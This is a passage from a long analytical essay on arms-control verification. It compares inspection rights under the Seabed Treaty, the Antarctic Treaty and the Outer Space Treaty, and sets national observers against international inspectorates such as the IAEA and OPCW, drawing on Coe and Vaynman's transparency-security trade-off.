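| Role of the coastal state | No role in verification | Notice of verification on its shelf and a part in it | May join consultation and further checks |

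The changes came in stages. A revised draft on 30 October added a role for the Security Council and a conference to review the treaty after five years. It also removed a rule that would have let each nuclear-armed party veto amendments.

Canada put forward a revised paper in New York in November. When the superpowers presented another draft in April 1970, Leonard said that Article III now included all of Canada's suggestions except international procedures and help from the Secretary-General. But Canada had asked for less in its November paper than in its first, and Nigeria complained that the revision had weakened the right to inspect on the continental shelf.

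*Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* contains a text that Roshchin had given Leonard on 13 April. The text already had the rule on unknown owners, but it did not require a report after further checks or mention UN procedures. The final treaty does both. It also includes a duty to continue negotiating against an arms race on the seabed, which Sweden had wanted and Leonard had still considered unnecessary in April.

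The Indian delegate, M. A. Husain, made the strongest case for access. He asked how anyone could know what was inside an installation if its owner could keep it closed and need not disclose its purpose. Leonard answered that a facility designed specifically for nuclear weapons would be recognisable from outside. Chalfont added that a government would hardly leave such weapons unguarded and would have to visit them often for maintenance.

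Their reply is convincing for a missile base, with its ships, cables and crews, but much weaker for a single sealed cylinder, because the same casing could hold a warhead or batteries. Leonard's government had defended the draft partly by arguing that nobody would bother to hide just one or two weapons. If that assumption was wrong, Husain's objection was still valid.

### What coastal states feared

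The continental shelf is the seabed that extends from a country's coast. Under a 1958 convention, the coastal state alone may explore it for oil and other resources, and foreigners need its consent for research there. A ship searching the shelf for weapons would use much the same sonar as one surveying it for a pipeline or an oil well. Coastal states worried that foreign ships could claim to be checking compliance with a treaty while gathering information they would otherwise need permission to collect.

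According to the United Nations' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed*, several governments wanted the draft treaty to better protect their rights over the continental shelf and give them a part in verification. Leonard thought they were worrying too much. He said that exploiting the seabed took men and heavy equipment and could not be done "by a ghost ship in the night". He was talking about extracting resources, however, and not about mapping the seabed, which a ship can do fairly quickly and without leaving a trace.

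The final treaty requires observers to show "due regard" for coastal states' rights to explore and exploit their continental shelves. Under Article IV, the treaty does not affect any state's position on the law of the sea. A foreign ship does not have to notify the coastal state before it starts observing, although Canada had proposed this requirement for verification on the shelf.

The General Assembly approved the treaty in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. The three Latin American countries all claimed rights out to 200 miles, which is probably why they were reluctant to support a treaty that let foreigners observe beyond twelve miles.

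Other coastal states joined but attached declarations with their own interpretations. The State Department's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty* and the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* record the main exchanges:

| Party and date | What it declared | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1972 | It may inspect or remove any weapon or device on its shelf | The United States agreed only that the treaty left existing rights unchanged |
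| India, 1973 | Other states may not use its shelf for military purposes, and it may remove or destroy what they put there | The United States answered that exclusive rights on the shelf covered only natural resources |
| Yugoslavia, 1974 | Observers must notify the coastal state before working above its shelf | Britain and the United States rejected this and said it had come too late |
| Mexico, 1984 | It may remove or destroy any military equipment on its shelf | Australia, the United States and West Germany objected |
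| Brazil, 1988 | "Observation" means only what a ship sees in the normal course of navigation | The United States and West Germany rejected this limit |

The declarations conflict with one another as well as with the American view. Brazil wanted to limit what foreign ships could do. Under its interpretation, a ship could not stop to lower a camera, so it would be unlikely to learn anything about an object in deep water. Canada, India and Mexico were more concerned about foreign equipment on their own continental shelves, and wanted to be able to inspect it without going through Article III.

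In its 1985 reply to Mexico, the United States said that a party could inspect a suspicious object only after consulting the state responsible, if it knew which state that was. It also said that the treaty did not deal with removing or destroying nuclear weapons. So even if Norway opened the cylinder and found a warhead, Article III would not give it a right to take the warhead away.

These exchanges did not settle the disagreement, and no court ruled on it. India repeated its position in January 1974, and the United States repeated its own that June. When China joined the treaty in 1991, it reserved its rights over the seabed next to its territorial sea. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*, that was towing sonar equipment about 75 miles south of Hainan. The ship was there to track submarines, not to check compliance with the treaty, but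 China might well respond the same way to a ship looking for seabed weapons in those waters.

### Listening for submarines

In 1971 the United States was better equipped than any other country to notice unusual activity on the ocean floor. In the 1950s its navy had begun to lay lines of microphones on the seabed and connect them by cable to stations on shore. It kept the purpose of this network, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), secret until 1991. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of miles through deep water, and analysts could recognise a submarine from the pattern of noise made by its engines and propeller.

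SOSUS was an example of national technical means and did not depend on any right in the treaty. It could help detect the ships and submarines that installed a weapon or returned to maintain it, but because it relied on sound, it could not detect a silent cylinder on the seabed.

The American operation to find and raise the Soviet submarine K-129 shows how much more a superpower could do than anyone else. The submarine sank in the North Pacific in March 1968 with nuclear missiles on board, and the Soviet navy failed to find it. American analysts estimated its position from underwater recordings, and an American submarine photographed the wreck later that year. In 1974 the CIA used a purpose-built ship to raise part of it from about 5,000 metres down. The Seabed Treaty does not ban accidental wrecks, but finding and examining a hidden weapon would take similar skills.

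Very few countries other than the great powers had the means to detect a violation. At the Seabed Treaty's first review conference, in 1977, the Dutch delegate said that his country and presumably most of the others represented there could not do so. They depended on the great powers for information.

The treaty lets a state verify with "full or partial assistance" from another party. A country that suspected a Soviet weapon could have asked the United States to send a submersible or share its recordings. But according to the September 1969 telegram, the clause creates no obligation to help. The United States might also have hesitated to share recordings that showed how well its network worked.

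A state that suspected its own protector would have been in a harder position. An American ally with doubts about an American installation could hardly have expected Washington to help, and asking Moscow instead would have caused a quarrel with Washington. Canada had suggested going through the UN Secretary-General for reasons like this. The final text permits "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations but does not set any up, and Japan was still asking in 1977 what they were. Proposals for a permanent inspection body failed.

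### Fifty years without a complaint

No party is known to have used the complaint procedure in Article III. The 1977 conference noted with satisfaction that nobody had needed the paragraphs on consultation, installations with unknown owners, referral to the Security Council and outside assistance, but this finding did not cover the right to observe. Nobody can count how often ships have in effect exercised that right, because states do not have to report observations and navies watch one another at sea anyway.

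The delegates disagreed about how reassuring this was. The Soviet delegate said he knew of no case that raised doubts about compliance. The American delegate also reported no evidence of a violation, but admitted that the practical effectiveness of Article III "remained untested". Canada, which had done much to shape the procedure, warned against using it as a precedent for other kinds of agreement. Jordan doubted that a state under suspicion would cooperate with its accuser.

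Japan wanted a committee of experts to establish the facts before a dispute reached the Security Council. The conference did not create one. It recorded that parties could agree to set up a group of experts for a particular case, but the suspected state could still refuse.

Later review conferences added little. According to FAS, the second, in 1983, concluded that the treaty was still important and effective, and the third, in 1989, confirmed the earlier results. At the 1983 conference, the American, British and Soviet governments reported no technological developments that affected the treaty, which several delegations found hard to believe. Sweden described how a state could build missile containers inside its territorial waters, then tow them out in a crisis and lower them to the seabed. The conference asked the UN Secretary-General to collect information on such developments, but only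 from official sources.

The parties agreed in 1989 not to hold another review conference before 1996. NTI reports that informal discussions in 1992 found no need for a fourth conference, and there has not been one since. The lack of complaints probably reflects real compliance, because a nuclear power gained little from fixing a missile to the seabed when it could put the same missile in a moving submarine. But the conferences had no independent search of the ocean floor to draw on, and most of the governments present could not have carried one out.

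### What searchers can find today

A state no longer needs its own deep-sea fleet to examine an object on the seabed. Commercial operators rent out underwater drones that can work at depths of 6,000 metres, so even a small country could hire one to look at the Norwegian cylinder. Finding it would be much harder. Seabed 2030, an international mapping project, had gathered modern depth measurements for about 27 per cent of the ocean floor by June 2025. Its target in deep water is one measurement for each square 400 or 800 metres wide, which is far too coarse to show a cylinder twelve metres long.

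Drones can produce much sharper images by scanning close to the bottom, but they search slowly. One that travels at five kilometres an hour and scans a strip a kilometre wide covers 120 square kilometres a day. At that rate, a single drone would take more than 30 years to search the Norwegian Sea, which covers about 1.4 million square kilometres. In the Australian-led search for the missing airliner MH370, ships scanned 120,000 square kilometres of the Indian Ocean between 2014 and 2017. They found two nineteenth-century shipwrecks but not the aircraft.

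Governments have a better chance of detecting a threat where they already know what to watch. Since explosions broke the Nord Stream pipelines in September 2022, countries around the Baltic and the North Sea have watched seabed cables and pipes much more closely. Operators can send laser pulses down an ordinary fibre-optic cable to detect vibrations along it, such as those from a dragging anchor. Identifying who is responsible can still be difficult. Seismometers recorded the Nord Stream explosions at once, but Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations in February 2024 without publicly naming a culprit.

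Satellites can also follow the ships needed to lay a large installation, including some that switch off their tracking signals. This supports the American argument of 1969 that other countries would notice a missile base under construction. A submarine that released one cylinder and left would be much harder to detect, and if the cylinder needed no maintenance, no ship would return and reveal its position.

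## Should states inspect each other or use an international body?

Each government chooses its Antarctic observers from among its own nationals, decides when and where to send them, and pays for the trip. The main alternative is an international inspectorate, a permanent body that inspects on behalf of all parties. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. That convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites and also allows challenge inspections, in which one party asks the OPCW to search a suspicious site in another party's territory.

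| | Antarctic Treaty | IAEA, routine inspection | OPCW, challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Nationals of the inspecting state | Agency staff | OPCW staff |
| Who decides to inspect | Any Consultative Party | The agency | Any party, unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it |
| Can the host reject an inspector? | No | Yes | Only in advance |
| Who pays | The inspecting state | All members | All members |

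### Neutral inspectors in Korea

According to CSIS, the United States insisted on a right to send its own inspectors to Antarctica because of its trouble with multinational inspection in Korea. The armistice of July 1953 allowed both sides to replace troops and weapons but not to add any, and they set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check this. Any country that had sent no combat troops to the war counted as neutral. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia.

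Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* describes the supervisory commission's ten fixed inspection posts, five in each half of Korea, and its ten mobile teams in reserve. Both armies knew where the posts were, so either could try to bring in extra guns by another route. The supervisory commission had no power to act on what it found. Under the armistice terms that Gabriel Jonsson quotes, it reported to a military commission, which passed the reports to the two sides' commanders.

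In 1954 the Swedish member told a UN committee that nobody had carried out any control in North Korea for many months, according to a New Zealand newspaper article, *Arms Inspection In Korea*. The next year, the Swedes recommended abolishing the commission. In 1956 *Time* magazine reported that inspectors moved freely in the South, while the communist members obstructed them in the North wherever there were violations. That May, according to *Korean Truce Supervision*, Washington told its wartime allies that they should soon take steps to abolish the commission. Press reports from one side of the Cold War need some caution, but Charles University also cites internal reports that North Korea obstructed inspections by giving false information and failing to help.

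The connection with Antarctica is plausible but poorly documented. In its 1959 position paper, the U.S. State Department demanded an effective right of inspection "by the U.S." but did not mention Korea. The timing fits, since the United States gave up on the Korean commission only two years before it invited other governments to negotiate over Antarctica.

The Korean experience is also weak evidence against international inspectorates in general. Each side chose half the inspectors, so either side's nominees could stall an investigation. A professional staff under one director avoids that problem, but in 1959 the IAEA was two years old and had hardly begun inspections.

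### Early inspections in Antarctica and at nuclear plants

James Simsarian's *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1966) compared the two systems while both were new. He described both as arms control programmes of limited scope. National teams could look anywhere in Antarctica for military activity, while IAEA teams inspected nuclear material and facilities to check that they were not used for military purposes. The agency had 96 member states, but so far only the twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty could send observers.

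For the first American round of inspections, in January 1964, the observers split into two groups, according to the U.S. State Department. One visited Argentine, British and Chilean stations, and the other visited French, New Zealand and Soviet stations with an interpreter. The observers at the Soviet stations included Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Victor Scheffer, a biologist.

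The IAEA inspected civilian plants in the United States, which had opened them partly to encourage other countries to accept inspection. From 1962 the agency inspected four American reactors, and the US government sent it regular reports on their operation and nuclear material. In August and September 1967 a team of ten stayed at a privately owned plant in West Valley, New York, while the plant processed fuel from the Yankee reactor (Downing, 1968, *International Inspections in the U.S.*).

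Observers in Antarctica could go anywhere at any time, whereas the IAEA could inspect only what a state had placed under its supervision. The IAEA's 1965 rules based the number of routine visits to a reactor on the amount of nuclear material involved, and allowed access at all times only for the largest amounts.

IAEA inspectors and Antarctic observers also had different tasks. IAEA inspectors compared a known quantity of uranium or plutonium with the operator's accounts. Antarctic observers had no accounts to check. They were trying to confirm that there was no military activity at all, so they needed to be able to look everywhere.

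Antarctic observers are not known to have ever found a breach of the arms control rules. The IAEA first formally found a state in breach of its obligations in 1991, when it reported on Iraq after the country's defeat in the Gulf War. Its inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme, part of which was at a nuclear centre they were inspecting. National observers with the same limited access might well have missed it too. The agency's members responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

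### Whose findings do others believe?

The main advantage of an international inspectorate is that other governments have more reason to trust it than a single state's inspectors. In early 2003 American leaders said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of this. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own search found no revived programme. The IAEA's independence had not made its most powerful member accept its findings.

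In Antarctica, other governments can usually rely only on the inspecting state's account of what its observers saw, so they can't tell whether that state left something out to protect an ally or exaggerated to embarrass a rival.

A permanent staff can also build up expertise that a team put together for one trip will lack. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant, and analysis of the particles they collected showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. By contrast, only one of the four Americans on the first joint inspection with Russia in 2012 had military experience, according to his account for the U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association. He was also the team's designated arms control inspector.

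Governments can still send very good inspectors when they want to. *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica*, a newspaper report from the 1960s, lists the head of the State Department's Soviet desk as a member of the next American team. The Soviet Union could not refuse to admit him. But a host state can keep out the IAEA's best inspectors, which limits the usefulness of the agency's expertise. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country.

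### Keeping secrets

An Antarctic observer reports to a foreign government, which may be hostile to the state being inspected. American officials had to consider this in 1961, when the Navy asked how to handle classified papers on ships that foreigners might inspect. Owen (1961), in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, suggested that observers could examine books and documents only enough to confirm that they were papers. American staff would stop them from reading anything secret or confidential.

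The proposal would have protected codes and orders, but it would also have let any host withhold written evidence of a violation. The United States had insisted on an effective right to inspect Soviet stations, but under this proposal it could hardly have objected if the leaders of those stations had withheld documents from American observers.

International inspectors have a duty to keep what they learn confidential, which should make a host more willing to show them sensitive things. But they may still have ties to their own governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN Special Commission, which ran those inspections, relied heavily on experts lent by governments. Employing permanent inspectors directly reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In Antarctica individual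 governments send the observers, so the host at least knows which government will see their notes.

### Who pays, and who gets to take part?

The IAEA spends well over €100 million a year on nuclear inspections and related work. One reason is that keeping track of nuclear material can take a large team weeks at a single plant, as with the ten inspectors who stayed at West Valley. A round of Antarctic inspections costs much less in total, but one government or a few must pay for all of it.

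Relying on states to inspect each other puts poorer states at a disadvantage. Uruguay has one of the most inspected stations in Antarctica but had never carried out a round of inspections itself by 2023. Even Australia, which is rich and very active in Antarctica, found it difficult to contribute to inspections because most stations are far from its own, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. At the IAEA, by contrast, richer members pay most of the budget, and a member with no inspectors of its own still receives the agency's conclusions.

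However, nuclear inspection is also unequal in which states it covers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, but it exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, though these have opened some civilian plants voluntarily. In Antarctica, any Consultative Party that can get there may inspect American, Chinese and Russian stations, just as it may inspect any other country's.

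### Who is willing to accuse?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international staff carry out challenge inspections with a right of access close to the Antarctic one. A party may ask the OPCW to inspect any site, declared or not, in another party's territory. The host cannot refuse the inspection, though it may cover equipment or documents that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

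No state asked for a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and none is known to have done so since. The United States has not requested an inspection in Russia, even though it has accused Russia of violating the convention since 2018, when a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury.

A state that requests an inspection has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has used the delay to remove the evidence, the accused state looks innocent. It may also demand an inspection in return.

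Under the Antarctic Treaty, governments never have to give a reason for an inspection, so they can inspect a station without implying an accusation. In January 2026, the United States inspected a Chinese station without accusing China of anything, and visited Australian and Indian stations on the same trip. Frequent visits to friends as well as rivals make it easier to inspect a state suspected of a violation without starting a quarrel. A right that states keep for emergencies is harder to use because everyone will treat its first use as an accusation.

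An international inspectorate can sometimes make the accusation itself, so that no single government has to. After finding discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium figures, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two undeclared sites there. North Korea refused, and that April the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. The agency had, however, used American satellite photographs to make its case.

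A finding can be easier to follow up when the inspectorate has a governing body that votes. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. A year later the organisation's members suspended Syria's voting rights, by 87 votes to 15. The Antarctic Treaty's annual meeting has no comparable procedure and decides by consensus, so a Consultative Party accused of a breach could block a finding against itself.

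### Joint teams and fisheries inspectors

Governments can get some of the benefits of an inspectorate by inspecting together. South Africa told the contact group reporting to the 2017 Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting that joint teams are more objective because members from different countries can check one another's judgement. Argentina wanted each country to supply a fair share of the team, because one guest on another government's inspection adds little. South Africa and a coalition of environmental groups suggested that richer parties could pay for poorer ones to take part.

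The United States pointed out that joint teams make surprise more difficult because more governments have to know the plan. Friendly partners may also overlook the same things. But joint teams avoid the main flaw of the Korean commission, since each Consultative Party can still inspect alone if its partners will not go. Britain and Norway said in 2017 that each government must be free to choose whether to take part, and the United States opposed any official policy favouring either joint or separate inspections.

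The environmental coalition also suggested that a government could invite and transport observers from several countries to inspect its own stations. This would give inexperienced countries practice and access to places they could not otherwise reach. It would not help catch a host with something to hide, because the host would choose the date.

Inspection of Antarctic fishing falls between the two models. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the ship-based inspection system under the 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life as intricate. Member governments supply the inspectors, who may board other members' fishing vessels, but an international commission sets the rules and circulates the reports. The country whose flag the vessel flies is responsible for punishing violations.

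Common rules have not ensured follow-up. In January 2020 a New Zealand air force plane photographed a Russian vessel, the *Palmer*, apparently fishing in a closed area of the Ross Sea. New Zealand asked the commission to put the vessel on its list of illegal fishing boats. Russia disputed the evidence and was able to block the listing because the commission also works by consensus.

### Would an Antarctic inspectorate work?

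The parties already have a legal basis for something like an inspectorate. Article 14(2)(b) of the Environmental Protocol lets the annual treaty meeting name observers itself and set the procedures for their inspections. France noted in 2017 that the meeting had never used this power, and thought that using it could help identify the right places to inspect and motivate governments to take part. The contact group recommended that the meeting discuss the option.

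Harding and colleagues went further in 2016 and recommended an independent inspectorate, a formal schedule of inspections, and compulsory reporting and follow-up. An inspectorate could visit the remote stations that national teams neglect, and return to sites like Molodezhnaya to check whether anyone had cleaned them up. Countries without ships or aircraft would also get findings that did not come from a rival.

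The oldest objection to an international body is about sovereignty. Before the 1959 conference, several governments were interested in a permanent body to administer the treaty, but the idea got little support, according to Klotz's *America on the Ice*. The Latin American countries feared it would gradually erode their territorial claims. When India tried to raise Antarctica at the UN General Assembly in 1956 and 1958, countries already active on the continent resisted, and India backed down.

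According to the US National Academies, the treaty that followed had neither a permanent secretariat nor multilateral inspections. The parties have since set up a secretariat in Argentina, one of the countries that had worried about their claims. Claimants can evidently accept a permanent body with modest powers, though they would find administrative staff much less threatening than station inspectors.

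Who would control an inspectorate is probably a bigger problem today. Its budget, staff and choice of stations would presumably need consensus at the annual meeting, where China, Russia and the United States could each object. A government that disliked a planned inspection could hold up the money for it. A published schedule would also give every station advance warning, unless the inspectors could choose their dates in secret.

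An international inspectorate would also have a problem with transport. It would have to borrow ships or aircraft from the national programmes it was inspecting, or buy and run its own, which would be expensive for a continent with only 76 stations.

A small common programme seems more realistic than a full inspectorate. The annual meeting could name a few observers for a season and send them to stations that nobody has inspected for decades, while governments keep their right to send their own teams anywhere. Article 14(2)(b) covers only environmental inspections, so the meeting's authority alone would not allow these observers to check for military activity. But if their governments also named them as observers under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, they could carry out both kinds of inspection on the same visit.

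## Why was inspection cheaper in empty places?

Inspectors may learn more than they came to find out, whoever employs them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it weakens the state being inspected. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

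The trade-off helps explain why the three treaties allow such different kinds of access. Antarctica had stations but few secrets, and its treaty gives the strongest right to inspect. The weakest right is in the Seabed Treaty, which covers an area where the United States had valuable listening equipment. The Moon fits less well, because it had no stations and so no secrets to protect, yet the superpowers agreed only to visits after notice.

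### How much inspection is enough?

Coe and Vaynman model two rival states that bargain repeatedly. One could build weapons in secret. The other watches for signs of this and may respond by attacking or by building its own weapons, which would be costly for both. An agreement not to arm avoids these costs, but lasts only while both states prefer to keep it.

The state that could arm will keep the agreement if inspectors are likely enough to catch it cheating, which sets a minimum level of access. Access also has a maximum level, because the inspecting state will break the agreement if it has learned so much that it would do better to exploit the information. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement with inspections can work. The results are similar when both states can arm and each inspects the other.

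In a simplified example with invented numbers, keeping the agreement is worth 20 points more to the host than losing it. A secret weapons programme would set the host back 1 point a year and have a one-in-ten chance of success each year. A finished weapon would leave the host 120 points better off than if the agreement simply collapsed. A year of cheating therefore brings an expected gain of 12 points, or 11 after subtracting the point lost to running the programme.

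The host loses the agreement's 20 points if inspectors detect the programme before it succeeds, or if it succeeds and the other state learns of the weapon. Without inspectors, the chance of losing the agreement is only 10 per cent and the expected loss is 2 points, so the host cheats. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished programme, the chance of losing the agreement rises to 55 per cent and the expected loss to 11 points. This cancels the gain from cheating, so inspectors need at least a 50 per cent chance of detection.

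Now suppose that the agreement is worth 12 points more to the inspecting state than a conflict would be. Its inspectors also pick up other useful information, and the more thoroughly they search, the more they learn. How much this would help in a conflict depends on what else is nearby:

| Other secrets nearby | Advantage gained for every 10 percentage points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the host can safely allow |
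|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 1 point | 50% | 100% |
| Some | 2 points | 50% | 60% |
| Many | 3 points | 50% | 40% |

A host can safely open everything to inspection where there are few secrets, but where there are many, any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating also gives the inspecting state a reason to break the agreement.

States can avoid the problem if they can detect cheating without entering. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships without providing for inspections, because battleships took years to build and were very hard to hide. Inspection also matters less if cheating would bring little benefit. If the weapon in the example were worth 30 points instead of 120, the expected gain from a year of cheating would be only 2 points, and the host would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

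States sometimes want to hide a shortage. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of some war materials had become dangerously low, and it did not want other countries to find out. Foreign inspectors who found an empty storeroom in Portsmouth could therefore have learned of a military weakness, whereas American observers who found one at a Soviet station in Antarctica would have learned almost nothing about the Soviet army in Europe.

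### Telling uses apart and keeping secrets separate

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add two features of the technology itself. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on how the equipment looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

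Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are more likely to learn about other weapons or about valuable commercial products. The combination of the two features affects what kind of agreement is possible:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with or without inspections | Warships: agreements that states check from outside |
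| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear plants: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: no agreements |

Nuclear plants show why the two features need separate measures. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials considered IAEA inspections in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but this worry was limited to the nuclear industry.

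Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 historical episodes they examined strongly support their theory. The result is impressive, although they graded the cases themselves and knew how each had turned out.

Their categories describe technologies, but the three treaties govern places. The radios, ships and aircraft used in Antarctica had many other uses, so the technology alone would suggest that governments would restrict inspections there. But the equipment was far from nearly everything else, and this distance protected other secrets much as a specialised technology does. A radio at a Soviet station might have been the same model as one on a Soviet destroyer, but inspectors at the station could not see the destroyer, which was thousands of miles away.

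Ships were the main exception, because naval vessels carried secret equipment, such as code machines, to Antarctica. The treaty's limits on inspecting ships therefore fit the theory, but the drafters had another reason to be careful, because Article VI preserves states' existing rights on the high seas.

### Do the three treaties fit?

The Outer Space Treaty gives a right to visit stations on the Moon but no right to inspect satellites, so it needs two columns in a comparison.

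| | Antarctica, 1959 | Moon, 1967 | Earth orbit, 1967 | Seabed, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was there | Research stations | A few uncrewed probes | Satellites, including spy satellites | American listening equipment, among other things |
| Secrets at risk | Few | Hardly any | Many | Many |
| Did Washington think it could check the ban without entry? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right of access | Entry at any time | Entry after notice | None | Observation, with entry usually only by agreement |

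The difference between the Moon and orbit is good evidence for the trade-off, because the same governments negotiated both parts of the treaty at the same time. They allowed inspection on the Moon, where they had almost nothing, but not in orbit, where they had spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe write that the treaty has no provisions for monitoring. That is true of orbit, but the treaty does include a right to visit stations on the Moon.

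American officials considered inspecting launches, according to Vaynman and Volpe, but feared that the Soviets would then demand to inspect launches of American spy satellites. They also thought neither side had much reason to put warheads in orbit secretly, since ballistic missiles were cheaper and more effective. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he would rather rely on American sensors than on international inspectors, even though verification might be difficult.

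The seabed negotiations provide even better evidence that the American position on inspection depended on where American secrets were. The United States had demanded access to stations on the Moon, but three years later it refused a Soviet offer of access on the seabed. The two governments would not have changed sides if their views on inspection had been fixed.

The Soviet offer may not have been entirely sincere, since the same draft would have banned American listening equipment. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse. But the American refusal in 1969 is informative whatever the Soviets intended.

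Orbit and the seabed also show a weakness in Vaynman and Volpe's measure of integration. They rate early satellites as having few uses, which should have made inspection fairly safe. But a spy satellite was itself a secret, even if inspecting it would have revealed nothing about tanks or submarines. The same was true of the underwater listening network. Coe and Vaynman's broader question of what secrets inspectors would find in a place fits both cases better.

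The theory does not easily explain the Moon. The superpowers had even less to hide there than in Antarctica, so they should have been at least as willing to allow entry at any time. Soviet leaders may have worried about what a visitor could learn from a future Soviet base, because their spacecraft and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites in the early 1960s. But the Soviet delegates talked about safety, and there is no direct evidence that they were protecting technology.

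The trade-off also explains little about how often states will use their rights. Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of running inspections out of their model because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of weapons or war. Antarctica's remoteness made inspection easy to accept, but it also made inspections hard to carry out, so their cost matters a good deal there.

A place may also fill up after states have agreed to open it. By the late 1970s satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could expose too much sensitive information.

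States accepted inspection rights in Antarctica and on the Moon before they had much in either place to protect. Those now building satellite ground stations in Antarctica are bound by a rule that earlier governments accepted when Antarctic stations held little more than scientific instruments and supplies, and they might not accept it today.

### Other possible explanations

The United States hoped to set a precedent, which helps explain some of its demands. Goldberg cited Antarctica when he asked for access to the Moon. But that hope does not explain why the Soviet Union agreed in 1959, since a government that opposed inspectors on its own soil had good reason to avoid a precedent. It also does not fit the American refusal in 1969, when the Soviet Union was offering to extend the precedent to the seabed.

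Sovereignty explains more than emptiness does. Freezing the territorial claims made access easier to agree on in Antarctica, and coastal states' rights made it harder on the seabed. But sovereignty should have been the smallest obstacle on the Moon, where the treaty bans territorial claims altogether, and the right to visit there is still weaker than in Antarctica.

The emptiness of these places may help explain why Moscow accepted any of these arrangements. An American government paper of 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, attributed two main objections to the Soviets: inspectors might help the United States choose military targets, and they would be an outside authority on Soviet territory. Neither objection applied strongly in Antarctica. Coe and Vaynman take Soviet consent there as a sign that Moscow did not reject inspections elsewhere on principle.

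Safety matches the order of the three rights as well as secrecy does. An unexpected visitor is a nuisance at an Antarctic station, a possible danger at a lunar one and a serious danger at an installation under thousands of metres of water. Safety probably best explains the notice requirement on the Moon. It does not explain why the superpowers left out launch-pad inspections, which would have let people examine a satellite without going into space. Safety was also not Washington's only concern on the seabed.

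The number of sites also matters, though this explanation partly overlaps with the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors need more access when a state could hide a weapon in many places. The Soviet Union had only a handful of bases in Antarctica, so a few observers could have visited them all. Nobody could search the whole ocean floor. However, the Moon had no stations to visit in 1967, and the Outer Space Treaty still did not include a stronger inspection right.

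Weak verification was tolerable in orbit and on the seabed because a hidden weapon there would have added little to the missiles that the superpowers already had. The stakes were low in Antarctica too, but the United States still insisted on a strong right of inspection there, which low stakes cannot explain.

Timing may partly explain the American demand for inspection. In December 1959 the United States had no working spy satellite, and its first successful one returned pictures the following August. Washington therefore needed people on the ground in Antarctica more than it might have ten years later. With only three treaties to compare, and several differences between them, nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed.

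### How inspectors got into working missile sites

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the hardest case to explain if inspection needs an empty place. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, agreeing to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The stakes were high because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Under the treaty, inspectors entered working military sites in both countries.

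Earlier agreements had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. Satellites alone could not monitor the intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and had mobile launchers that could move at night.

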